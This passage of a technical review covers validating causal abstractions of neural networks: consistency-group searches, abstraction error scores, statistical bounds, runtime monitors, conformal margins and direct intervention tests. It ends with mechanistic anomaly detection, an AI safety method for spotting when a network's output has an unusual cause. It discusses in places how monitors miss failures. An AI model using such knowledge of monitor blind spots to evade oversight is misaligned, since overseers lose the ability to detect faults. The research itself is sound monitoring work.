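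The 88% is the best result among several combinations, on a very small task. The search for where GPT-2 stored each variable also used 4,096 training examples, as many as there are ordered pairs of the 64 inputs, so the swaps used for evaluation had probably appeared in training. For arithmetic, the search used 256,000 training examples, about a quarter of the million possible pairs, and the combined models also covered more inputs than their parts at high thresholds.

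### Dense groups in larger networks

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, extended the search to language models with billions of parameters. They start with inputs that the network answers correctly. Next they look for a candidate alignment, a place in the network that seems to store the high-level variable. They then build a graph in which a line means that swaps in both directions agree for every high-level variable, and search it for dense groups, which they call buckets. A group qualifies if lines connect at least 98% of its pairs. (They also train a classifier to assign unseen inputs to the groups.)

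The search starts from a well-connected input and keeps adding the input that leaves the group densest, until any addition would take the density below 98%. It does this from ten starting points and keeps the largest group.

The first test used a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are comparisons between pairs of symbols. It began with a deliberately crude hypothesis containing only the final output, and found a place in layer 7 where swaps transferred the output with an IIA of about 78%. The search then divided the inputs by whether "p and q" was true. Swaps within each group mostly worked, but swaps between the groups often failed.

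This happens because the place stores only r. After a swap, the network combines the base's "p and q" with the source's r, while the hypothesis predicts the source's complete output. The network's output always matches the prediction if "p and q" has the same value in the base and the source. Otherwise, they match only if the source's r is true. If p, q and r are independent and each is true half the time, the IIA should be 81%, close to the measured 78%.

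Li and colleagues then added "p and q" to the high-level model as a separate variable and repeated the search, which separated p from q. This recovered the whole formula from a hypothesis that began with only the output. When an abstraction fails on a recognisable group of inputs, adding the missing variable may be better than excluding the group, because the claim then still covers those inputs.

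The next task was entity binding, in which a model must track which items belong together. Each prompt gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then a question such as "Who filled the cup?" The hypothesis was that the model first finds the position of the right statement and then looks up the name there. In a graph of 512 correctly answered prompts, only 24% of the pairs were consistent. The dense group consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last, and the hypothesis failed for most questions about the middle ones. Other researchers had already found this pattern by checking the positions one at a time, and the agreement is good evidence that the search can find a real boundary.

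A density of only 24% is compatible with an abstraction that holds for every pair within a group of almost half the inputs and fails for every other pair, because a group containing half of the inputs contains only about a quarter of the pairs. A claim about coverage therefore needs the percentage of inputs rather than the percentage of pairs.

The results of the third task, factual recall, need more caution. Li and colleagues looked in Llama-3.1-8B for a part that stored a city's language separately from its country, continent and time zone. Their best candidate had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out examples, and about 10% of the pairs in the graph were consistent. Yet they found one dense group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%.

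Swapping one English-speaking city for another should leave the answer at "English", but the answer would also stay the same if the swapped part had no effect on it. So the 98% is weak evidence that this part stores the language. The logic inputs for which "p and q" is true have the same problem, since their output is always true. The earlier clique searches avoided this problem by requiring some swaps that changed the answer, but the definition of a consistent pair in *Bucketing the Good Apples* has no such requirement. One answer-changing swap among thousands would not be enough either. Reporting a group's IIA separately for the swaps that should change the answer would be more informative.

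A group can meet the 98% threshold even if some of its members are consistent with no others. If a search adds two such inputs to a group of 200 that are all consistent with each other, 401 of the resulting 20,301 pairs fail. The density is still just above 98%, so the search would accept both inputs. An investigator concerned with a protected variable could also set a minimum for each member, such as consistency with 98% of the others.

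### Consistency is a property of pairs

In the logic task, if the place in layer 7 stores only r, an input where "p and q" is false and r is true is consistent with every input where "p and q" is false and with every input where r is true. The two groups cannot merge, because the first contains inputs whose output is false, and copying r from one of these into an input where "p and q" is true leaves the output true, although the hypothesis predicts false.

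Whether an input belongs to a consistent group therefore depends on the other members. The holding set is made up of single states, but it is defined relative to a list of allowed interventions. With interchange interventions, every source adds an item to that list, so enlarging the group makes the test harder to pass for every input already in it. A claim based on such a group should specify the sources as well as the bases. For example, "the abstraction holds for questions about statement 9" is incomplete without specifying which statements the swapped values may come from.

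A planner's actions also belong on the list of interventions. If an action has an effect that no swap between members produces, the investigator has to test it separately.

### Errors that swaps miss

Interchange interventions change only the parts of a system that correspond to high-level variables, so they can miss the influence of everything else. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared over thirty ways of scoring an abstraction, including IIA. They used ten systems for which experts agree on a good high-level model, including a simulated gas of 128 particles (summarised by the ideal gas law), a predator-prey population, a gene network and the MOS 6502 processor. For each system they also made broken abstractions by changing the high-level model, the map or the conditions. They wanted scores of at most 0.10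 for good abstractions and at least 0.15 for broken ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Scores based on comparing outputs, matching probability distributions or measuring sensitivity to inputs did not separate good from broken abstractions reliably. Scores based on interventions did better, but not all of them were good enough. Méloux and colleagues also built six small examples with subtle faults, and IIA detected only two of these. The one kind of score that detected all six was their own Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). In the notation used earlier, it is the average error over randomly chosen interventions:

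CAE = average over i of d( τ(Run(L, i)), Run(H, ω(i)) )

One version chooses an intervention on the high-level model and randomly picks a low-level intervention that corresponds to it. The other chooses a low-level intervention and translates it into a high-level one. Both sometimes assign random values to the low-level variables that τ ignores. If the high-level model correctly omits these variables, changing them should not affect anything it predicts.

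In one of the six examples, the high-level model is a chain from X to M to Y, and the system contains two further variables, a and b, that the map ignores. A hidden rule switches Y on whenever a and b differ. They are normally equal, so the rule has no visible effect, and an experimenter can find it only by disturbing a and b, not by intervening on X and M. The same test would expose the mistake in the panel, where τ ignores the switch X1.

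The test of ignored variables can push a system into states it would never reach in operation. In another example, M can take the values 0 to 3, but the system produces only 0 and 2. Two high-level models differ only in what they predict when M is 1. The benchmark treats one as valid and the other as invalid, although both would be valid if the claim covered only reachable states. Disturbing the ignored variables here also raised the valid model's error, which made the two models harder to distinguish. The evidence for this part of the CAE comes mostly from the small examples, because at most two of the ten larger systems have any ignored variables.

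Two of the gas simulations are the most relevant to a restricted claim. The ideal gas law works at low density and high temperature. Méloux and colleagues made it fail by raising the density in one case and lowering the temperature in the other, without changing the law or the map. The CAE can therefore be used to score the same abstraction in different regions, but it does not find the boundary between them. In the benchmark, the researchers chose the regions themselves. An investigator could divide the range of densities and temperatures into cells, measure the CAE in each, and keep the cells with a small error. Because the CAE is an average, the investigator would still need to count changes to a protected variable separately.

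In most of the systems, 30 interventions were enough to tell a broken abstraction from a good one. Rarer faults took more. In one experiment, a network ranked the numbers in a list by size, and the faulty high-level model was wrong only if the first number was the smallest. In a list of length ℓ, this has a probability of 1/ℓ, and detecting the fault with 95% probability took about 2.5ℓ interventions. The complexity of the network made little difference. In general, the number of tests needed to find a fault is inversely proportional to the fraction of cases it affects.

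### What a clean test run proves

Suppose an investigator draws 3,000 interventions independently from some distribution, and the two models agree on all of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% when p is above about 0.1%. So the failure rate is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. For other numbers of tests with no failures, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

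| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The 30 interventions that exposed most of the broken abstractions in the benchmark are therefore too few to certify a good one, because an abstraction could pass all 30 and still fail in almost one case in ten. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit on the failure rate only from 0.10% to 0.16%, whereas in a clique search it would separate two inputs completely.

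The calculation requires independent tests, and swaps that share inputs are not independent. A thousand inputs give a million ordered pairs but only a thousand draws from the distribution. If one input in a thousand makes the abstraction fail, a sample of a thousand has a 37% chance of containing no such input, in which case all million swaps pass. Using each input only once gives 500 independent pairs, and if all 500 pass, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 0.6%.

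The calculation also does not apply to the data an investigator used to find the group. The search selected those inputs because their swaps agreed, so their success rate is high by construction. To estimate a group's failure rate, the investigator has to describe the group in terms that apply to new inputs, such as "questions about statements 0, 1, 2 and 9", then draw and test new inputs that fit the description.

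Even then, the limit is an average over the distribution of the tests. If one kind of state makes up 1% of that distribution, about 30 of the 3,000 tests will have involved it, so the limit for that kind of state alone is about 9.5%, not 0.1%. A planner may also choose actions that lead to such states much more often than the tests did. The tests give no limit for kinds of state that never came up.

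## Building a membership test for a predicted state

A membership test is a small program that takes the low-level state forecast for the next step and returns yes or no. To build one, an engineer chooses which variables the program reads and which combinations of their values it accepts. Many tests calculate a score, so the engineer must also choose a cut-off. The test must allow for errors in the forecast.

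Most of the available designs come from monitors, built between 2018 and 2021, that warn when an image classifier receives an input unlike its training data. These monitors store a summary of the network's internal values on the training data and check whether new values fit it. An engineer could store the tested states of a causal abstraction in the same way, but researchers appear to have tried this with only one classifier. Most of the performance figures below therefore come from monitors for unusual inputs or damaged networks.

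### Which variables to read

A membership test that reads only the high-level values cannot distinguish two low-level states that τ maps to the same value, although such a test is convenient because there are few high-level values and the planner already uses them. With its switches at (1,0), the panel has the low-level state 1,0,1,0,1, which τ maps to 0,1,1. Setting the relay to 1 with both switches off produces 0,0,1,0,1, which differs only in X1. τ discards X1, so it maps this state to 0,1,1 too. The chain passed its validation test in the second state, so a membership test that accepts every high-level state from the validation runs will also accept the first, which is dangerous.

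A test that reads every variable can also work poorly, because in a system with thousands of variables almost every state is new in some respect, and one abnormal value can get lost among the normal ones. In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) measured this on a small image classifier after flipping random bits in its stored weights. A distance based on eight summary quantities, such as the contrast of the image and the largest activation in one layer, detected heavy damage on 66.4% of images. The same kind of distance based on 128 average activations from a single layer detected it on 1.3%.

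Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, chose which hidden units to monitor by how strongly a small change in each would affect the network's output. In one experiment they monitored only a quarter of the 84 units in a layer. Choosing units by influence is sensible for a classifier, but it could omit variables that an abstraction needs. X2 has no effect on the pump, so a ranking by influence would drop it. But the high-level model depends on X2, and without it the test could not check whether the switches match. The test should therefore read the variables that affect the prediction in either model, including any that τ ignores.

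The low-level model must also forecast those variables. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built monitors for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checks six numbers for the aircraft's position and orientation. When they added fog or blur to the images, these numbers stayed the same, so this monitor could not detect the change. For that, they used two other monitors, which read properties of the image, such as brightness, and the internal values of the runway detector.

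### What shape to give the accepted set

In the tests on the panel, X1 and X2 each ranged from 0 to 1. The state (1,0) therefore passes a range check on each variable, but it breaks the rule X1 = X2. A range check doesn't record which values occurred together, and the abstraction fails on an unfamiliar combination like this one.

The table compares six kinds of test. The last column assumes that the test reads the two switches and that the tested settings are (0,0) and (1,1). The Hamming distance between two patterns of zeros and ones is the number of positions where they differ.

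| Test | What it stores | What it accepts | Main cost | Verdict on (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rule | A formula, such as X1 = X2 | Every state that satisfies the formula | Somebody has to know the rule | Reject |
| Range per variable | Two limits per variable | Any combination of values within the limits | Very low | Accept |
| Activation patterns | The on/off patterns seen in testing | Patterns within a chosen Hamming distance of a stored one | Practical up to about 200 variables | Reject at distance 0, accept at 1 |
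| Union of boxes | Two limits per variable for each box | States inside at least one box | Low, but grows with the number of boxes | Reject if each setting has its own box |
| Nearest neighbour | The tested states themselves | States close enough to a stored one | Storage and search grow with the number of tests | Reject if the allowed distance is below 1 |
| Learned classifier | The classifier's parameters | States on one side of a learned boundary | Usually needs examples of failure | Depends on its training |

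An explicit rule is the best choice when somebody knows where the abstraction stops working, because engineers can inspect the rule and prove properties of it. But the rule may not match the states that were tested. Dario and colleagues' rules for a normal landing include a roll of at most 10 degrees either way and a distance to the runway of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images in an existing dataset satisfied the rules, and the researchers discarded the rest. The opposite mismatch, where a rule admits untested states, is more dangerous for a planner.

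If nobody knows the rule, the engineer has to derive a shape from the tested states. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, used boxes:

1. Run the network on its training images and record the activations in a layer near the output, keeping only images that the network classifies correctly.
2. For each class of image, divide the records into clusters of similar activations.
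3. Store the smallest and largest value of every unit in each cluster. These limits form a box.
4. At run time, accept a new image if its activations lie inside one of the boxes for the class that the network predicts.

The check took less than a millisecond per image. Every recorded state lies in a box by construction, so a state outside all the boxes differs from every recorded one. A state inside a box may also differ from them, because boxes include space where no state was recorded. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) measures this space by dividing a box into cells. In its example with five points, one box around all the points covers 25 cells, while two boxes, one around each cluster, cover 7 in total. For the panel, a single box around (0,0) and (1,1) is equivalent to the range check and accepts (1,0),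 but a separate box around each point excludes it.

Wu and colleagues also store boxes for the network's mistakes. Their monitor accepts a state that lies only in boxes for correct decisions, and returns "uncertain" if the state also lies in a box for mistakes. It rejects everything else. This method would suit causal abstraction well, because the experiments used to find a validated set also show where the abstraction failed. Investigators could use the "uncertain" verdicts to choose where to test next.

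Henzinger and colleagues tried another shape, the octagon, which adds limits on pairs of variables. X1 − X2 was 0 in every test of the panel, so an octagon would contain the rule X1 = X2 without anyone specifying it. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables. On images of handwritten digits, octagons took 121 seconds and boxes 2 seconds. The boxes also gave better warnings, though they covered four layers of the network and the octagons only one. A causal model with 30 variables has only 435 pairs, so running time matters much less and octagons seem worth another try.

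Tests on activation patterns show how much the results depend on the allowed distance. Cheng and colleagues recorded whether each hidden unit was on or off for every correctly classified training image, and accepted new patterns within a chosen Hamming distance of a recorded one. They tested this on handwritten digits, 1.19% of which the network misclassified. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

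| Allowed distance | Images flagged | Flagged images that the network got wrong | Share of all the network's errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

A larger distance makes each warning more credible, but the monitor then misses most errors. For a protected variable, missed errors matter more than false alarms. Short patterns make the problem worse. Sateesan and Dushku tried 24-bit patterns but abandoned the design. They had to allow a distance of 10 to avoid frequent false alarms, and at that distance each of the five stored patterns accepts 27% of all possible patterns.

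The result also depends on which states go into the store. Suppose the test reads all five variables of the panel. The state at (1,0) is then 1,0,1,0,1, which differs in three places from the normal state with both switches off and in two from the normal state with both on. But it differs in only one place from 0,0,1,0,1, which an investigator produced by forcing the relay on. States that only an artificial intervention can produce belong in the store only if the claim is meant to cover them.

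### How boxes and ranges perform now

Nearest-neighbour tests can fit a set of tested states of any shape, but they have to store and search all of those states. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) compares them with an improved box monitor, which counts how many values fall outside the best-fitting box for each class, then averages the counts, weighted by the classifier's class probabilities. The table shows the share of familiar images that each test wrongly rejected when set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in 10 classes, and ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes.

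| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Boxes | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Very different | 20% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 34% | 34% |
| ImageNet-1K | Very different | 22% | 34% |
| ImageNet-1K | Similar | 66% | 71% |

Boxes do at least as well as nearest neighbours here, but the choice of test matters less than how similar the unfamiliar images are to the familiar ones. The rows for similar images are more relevant to a planner, because a state like (1,0) resembles the tested states in most respects. If a test rejected two thirds of the good states, the planner could make little use of its high-level model.

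Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026), in *RangeAD*, use a simpler score, the number of hidden units outside their usual range. On 12 tabular datasets, it ranked a random anomaly above a random normal case at least 79% of the time on average, against 76% for the best rival. It was also the fastest method they tried. But they suggest raising an alarm when, for example, 10% of the units are out of range, and a planner may need to react when only one variable is. A single switch in the wrong position could start the pump while hardly changing a count over hundreds of variables.

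Sateesan and Dushku saw this effect when they severely reduced the contrast of images. Checking the contrast alone caught 82.4% of the altered images, while a distance that combined contrast with seven other quantities caught 27.6%. Their final monitor therefore raises an alarm if any of the eight quantities is out of range.

### A classifier trained on the results of swaps

Li and colleagues trained a classifier to assign unseen inputs to their consistent groups. This classifier is the closest published example of a membership test for a causal abstraction.

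For the entity-binding task, they trained two versions. The first uses only the position of the statement that the question asks about. Counting from 0, it accepts statements 0, 1, 2 and 9 and rejects 3 to 8. The resulting group had an IIA of 90% and a density (the share of consistent pairs) of 81%, as we would expect if each direction of a swap failed independently 10% of the time. The second version uses features that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the original network's internal activations. Its group had an IIA of 98% and a density of 97%, so position alone does not fully describe where the hypothesis holds.

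A stricter classifier could score higher on both measures by accepting fewer inputs. The position rule accepts 40% of the questions if they are spread evenly over the ten statements.

For factual recall, a classifier that reads internal features assigned cities to the English, Spanish or "other" group with 90% accuracy. This is less impressive because labelling every city "other" would be right at least 55% of the time. Only about 10% of all pairs of cities were consistent, which means that the English and Spanish groups together can contain at most about 45% of the cities. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, but for a planner, wrongly placing a city in a trusted group is much worse than wrongly leaving one out.

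All these results come from unseen inputs drawn from the training distribution, with the same sentence templates and lists of names. Li and colleagues had also removed the inputs that the network answered incorrectly, which nobody can do at run time. This filter removed few prompts in the entity-binding task, where the network was more than 98% accurate. A change in the form of the input could also make the position rule fail. In a prompt with twenty statements, the rule would still accept statement 9, even though it is in the middle instead of at the end.

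The method also needs examples of failure in its training data. The panel's two familiar settings provide only successes, so a classifier trained on them would have no basis for rejecting (1,0).

### Where to put the threshold

The usual way to set a threshold is to choose a tolerable false-alarm rate. Sateesan and Dushku chose 1% and divided it equally among 16 limits, an upper and a lower one for each of their eight quantities. Each limit therefore cuts off the most extreme 0.0625% of the training values. On new images of the same kind as the training images, the monitor's false-alarm rate was 1.03%.

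The monitor flagged only 13.6% of images from an entirely different dataset, photographs of house numbers, and accepted the rest. It did much better at detecting harmful damage to the network's weights, flagging 88.1% of images on average. So a threshold set on familiar data controls false alarms but does not limit false acceptances, which depend on the kind of abnormality and on whether the variables the test uses respond to it.

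Summary scores can hide this weakness. The entropy of the network's output, one of the eight quantities, measures how uncertain the network's prediction is. It ranked house numbers above familiar images 83.6% of the time, but detected only 2.8% of the house numbers at a false alarm rate of 1%. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, warns that a deployed detector works at a single threshold, while the usual score averages over all thresholds.

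Investigators who have mapped where an abstraction fails can instead set the threshold from those failures. They can choose the loosest threshold that passes, say, no more than 1% of the known failures, and then measure how many good states it rejects. If it rejects most of them, the test probably uses the wrong variables. To check the threshold, they need new failures that weren't used to choose it. If none of 300 such failures passes, the false acceptance rate for failures of these kinds is below about 1% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for clean test runs.

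### Allowing for errors in the forecast

A predicted state can lie in the validated set even when the actual state does not. Suppose investigators have validated an abstraction for water pressures from 20 to 80, and the forecast is within 3 of the actual pressure in 95% of cases. If the forecast is 79, the actual pressure could be 82. The test should therefore accept only forecasts from 23 to 77, so that an error of up to 3 leaves the actual pressure within the validated range.

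With several variables, the test likewise accepts a forecast only if every state within the margin of error belongs to the validated set. For a box, this means moving each limit inwards by the margin. When the validated set consists of many small boxes, this can exclude much of it, because a separate box less than 6 units wide disappears if the margin is 3.

A switch has no values between 0 and 1, so the low-level model should supply a list of plausible positions instead of a margin. If X2 will certainly be 1 but X1 could be 0 or 1, the possible settings are (0,1) and (1,1). The switches don't match in (0,1), so the test should reject the forecast.

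Monitors for neural networks sometimes make the opposite adjustment and widen the ranges they accept. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, reports that small changes in lighting set off false alarms in a vehicle on a laboratory race track. Cheng calculated bounds on how far a slight disturbance of each training image could move the network's activations, and widened the stored ranges by those bounds. False alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, and the monitor detected darkness, ice and a construction site about as well as before. Widening the ranges assumes that states just outside the tested ones are harmless. A planner can't assume this near the edge of a validated set, because the abstraction may fail just beyond it.

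### Choosing the margin by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way to choose the margin from past errors without assuming that they follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. It takes three steps:

1. Collect n cases in which the low-level model made a forecast and somebody then observed the actual state. The model must not have used these cases in its training.
2. Calculate the size of the error in each case and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
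3. To allow a miss rate of α, use the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin.

With 99 cases and a miss rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. To see why this works, add the error of a new forecast to the list, which makes 100 errors. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It is no larger than the margin in 95 of them (ties can only help). In general:

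P(new error ≤ margin) ≥ 1 − α

The argument assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of the whole sequence. This holds for independent cases from a single distribution, but it fails if a sensor starts to drift partway through the sequence, and it usually fails for consecutive steps of one run.

A planner can break exchangeability by how it chooses actions. If it compares a thousand actions and picks the one with the best forecast, it will tend to pick one whose forecast is too optimistic. The problem is more obvious with the panel, where operators always threw both switches together, so past errors are weak evidence about forecasts for an action that flips only one. The calibration cases should come from trials of actions the planner selected, and engineers should repeat the calibration whenever they change the planner.

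Like the limit on the failure rate after a clean test run, the 5% is an average, so the margin could be too small every time for a kind of state that makes up 5% of cases. The guarantee also limits errors as a share of all forecasts, rather than of the forecasts the test accepts. In at most 5% of all cases, the test accepts a forecast and the actual state lies outside the validated set. If the test accepts only 10% of forecasts, up to half of the accepted ones could be wrong.

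### Plans of ten steps

A miss rate of 5% may be tolerable for a single step, but if misses occur independently, a ten-step plan has a 40% chance of at least one. Limiting the rate to 0.5% per step keeps that chance within 5%, however the misses depend on one another, because the chance of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the ten separate chances. If the dependence between misses is unknown, no higher rate, applied equally to every step, can guarantee the 5% limit.

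The stricter miss rate of 0.5% requires at least 199 calibration cases, compared with 19 for 5%, and with exactly 199 the margin is the largest error observed. Forecasts usually get worse further ahead, so each step should have its own margin, and each calibration run must cover all ten steps. If the margin is 3 for the first step and 12 for the tenth, the test accepts forecasts from 23 to 77 for the first but only from 32 to 68 for the tenth. If the test also sets separate margins for eight variables, the 5% is split across 80 comparisons, which leaves 0.0625% for each and requires at least 1,599 runs.

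Calibrating the plan as a whole takes less data. The engineer records only the largest error in each ten-step run and applies the conformal formula to these maxima. For a miss rate of 5%, 19 runs are enough. The resulting margin covers all ten steps at once. Later steps usually have larger errors, so the margin will be too cautious for the early ones unless the engineer first divides each error by the typical error at that step.

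False alarms accumulate over a plan in the same way. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares detectors, most of which raise alarms on about 4.9% of normal time steps. If the alarms were independent, such a detector would interrupt about 40% of harmless ten-step plans. For one detector, the researchers set the threshold from the highest score in each normal episode, which is the same idea as calibrating on the largest error in each run.

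## Testing the abstraction directly at the new state

A membership test applies old results to a new state. The alternative is to run the low-level model from the new state and see whether the high-level model gives the same answers there. For a predicted state s, a direct test has four steps:

1. Start the low-level model at s and the high-level model at τ(s), and let both run.
2. Choose some of the allowed interventions, translate each one with ω, and repeat both runs under each of them.
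3. Apply τ to every low-level result and measure its distance from the high-level result.
4. Reject the abstraction at s if any distance exceeds the tolerance, or if a protected variable differs at all.

The direct test applies the definition of the holding set to a single state, using a sample of interventions instead of the full list. It needs no store of tested states, so it can accept a state unlike any tested before if the abstraction works there. It can also reject a state in the middle of the validated set.

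### The panel at (1,0)

Suppose the planner forecasts switches at (1,0). The high-level chain starts from Y1 = 0, because X2 is 0.

| Intervention at (1,0) | Pump in the low-level model | Pump in the high-level model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Set X3 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set X3 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set X1 to 0, hold X2 at 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the run without an intervention shows a mismatch. The two models also agree in the last row, even though it tests the variable that the chain gets wrong, because a single run cannot test a claim that one variable has no influence on another. In the low-level model, flipping X1 from 1 to 0 while holding X2 at 0 stops the pump. In the high-level model, the pump is already off, so the flip does nothing. Checking only the pump's state after the flip would therefore lead us to accept the chain, but measuring how much X5 changed would lead us to reject it.

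The same comparison also reveals the error at (0,0), a state that any membership test would accept. The planner could therefore find the error before leaving that familiar state.

The runs must also last long enough for effects to appear. In the version of the panel with delays, the pump starts two steps after the switch moves, so a test that measured only the pump and stopped after one step would show no effect.

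### How many interventions to try

A planner with thousands of possible actions can't try them all in the low-level model. If it tries 30 at random and the two models agree every time, the high-level model could still be wrong for up to about 9.5% of the actions at this state, at 95% confidence, or about 95 actions out of 1,000.

As with over-optimistic forecasts, the planner may well pick one of those 95, so it should test the action it has chosen as well as a random sample. Checking one non-influence claim for one action in a deterministic model takes two low-level runs, one with the action and one without. The planner can compare all 1,000 actions in the high-level model and save the low-level runs for the action it chooses.

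The planner can also change the variables that τ ignores, as the Causal Abstraction Error does. For the panel, it would flip X1 and X4 one at a time. With 100 ignored variables this takes 100 flips, but it misses any effect that appears only when two variables change together. Checking for those effects would mean testing 4,950 pairs.

### Swapping values with states already tested

Interchange interventions offer a way to use the validation records in a direct test. The planner can swap internal values between the new state and some members of the validated set, then see whether the results match the high-level predictions. Swapping the relay's value between (1,0) and each of the two familiar settings gives four results:

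| Base | Source | Pump in the low-level model | Pump in the high-level model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| (0,0) | (1,0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1) | (1,0) | 1 | 0 |

Only copying the relay's value out of the new state exposes the mistake, so a test should include swaps in both directions. The test could accept the new state if, for example, at least 98% of the swaps between that state and a random sample of members agree.

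This two-way test is a construction from published parts, and nobody appears to have tried it as a runtime check. But Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried swaps in one direction, from the new input into familiar ones. They wanted to predict whether a language model had answered an unfamiliar prompt correctly. They call the method "counterfactual simulation":

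1. Take familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, and find where the network stores a variable of a known high-level model.
2. Run the network on the new prompt and record the value stored there.
3. Insert this value into runs on k familiar prompts.
4. Calculate the share of these k runs that give the output the high-level model predicts. A low share suggests that the answer to the new prompt is wrong.

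One of the five tasks was the sentence-completion task described earlier, in which the model must name the person who receives something. The other four were to judge whether a price lies between two limits, name a city's country, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and obey an instruction not to reveal anything about the Harry Potter books. Huang and colleagues then changed the prompts in ways that kept each task the same but made Llama-3-8B-Instruct less accurate.

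They compared counterfactual simulation with two common methods. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The other uses a probe, a classifier trained on the network's activations to separate right answers from wrong ones. They also tried a method of their own that needs less computation, "value probing", which trains a classifier to read the stored variable and uses its confidence as the score. The table gives each method's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

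| Task | Change to the prompt | Model's confidence (best version) | Probe on the last word of the prompt | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient | Names in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Price range | Another currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| City's country | Different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions | A misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
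| Harry Potter | Question rephrased | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes Huang and colleagues tried. On familiar prompts, the probe beat it on the price task, 0.96 to 0.91, and the model's own confidence was slightly better on the exam questions. Its advantage is that it holds up when conditions change. In one series of experiments, the worked examples in the prompt all came from a single country. As they moved from Vietnam to Suriname, the model's accuracy fell from 89% to 72% and the AUROC of its confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.92 and 0.95.

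Value probing is the closest method here to a membership test, because it reads the same variable without performing swaps at run time. It scored lower than the direct test on all five changes in the table, which is some evidence that a direct test is worth the extra computation. The comparison isn't quite fair to membership tests, though, since value probing reads only one variable and was not designed to describe a validated set.

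A correct answer is also different from a valid abstraction, because a network can reach a right answer by an unusual route or a wrong answer by its usual one. In the simplest version of the method, the predicted output in step 4 is the network's own answer to the new prompt. This version tests the link from the stored variable to the answer but not the link from the prompt to the variable. It would miss the mistake on the panel, because at (1,0) the relay is closed and the pump is running, and copying the relay's value into a familiar run starts the pump there too. To catch the wrong switch, the prediction must come from the high-level model applied to the new input, as in the table of swaps above.

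A good validation score does not guarantee a useful runtime test either. Variables with higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100%. Some variables in early layers had a strong effect on the output but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right.

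### Asking whether a behaviour has its usual cause

Work on AI safety has produced a more general version of the direct test, called mechanistic anomaly detection. Paul Christiano set out the idea in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a network has represented internally but does not report.)

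In Christiano's example, a diamond sits in a vault, and a neural network predicts what the security cameras will show. The owner has trusted cases in which the diamond appeared on camera because it was there. In a new case the network again predicts a picture of the diamond, but a robber may have replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the cameras. The predicted picture is the same in every case, so the owner has to look at how the network arrived at it.

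The proposal is to find an explanation of why the network predicts the diamond's appearance on the trusted cases, then check whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction in the new case. The normal explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If the robber swaps in a fake between two frames of video, the arrangement is not stable, so the explanation fails however good the fake is.

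Let f(x) measure some property of the network's output, such as how safe the diamond appears, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted data. For a new input x*, the test measures how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same causes that make f vary on the trusted data. Whether x* passes depends on whether the network handles it in the usual way, not on how unusual the input looks.

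Christiano also suggests toy problems, one of which suits a direct test very well. The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells that follow fixed rules, and a "glider" is a small pattern that travels diagonally across it. Two sensors are at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75). In every trusted case, the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first because a single glider has passed over both. In a new case, two separate gliders might trigger the sensors with the same timing. We can distinguish the two cases by deleting the glider just after it passes the first sensor and continuing to run the game. If the second sensor still fires, something other than that glider triggered it.

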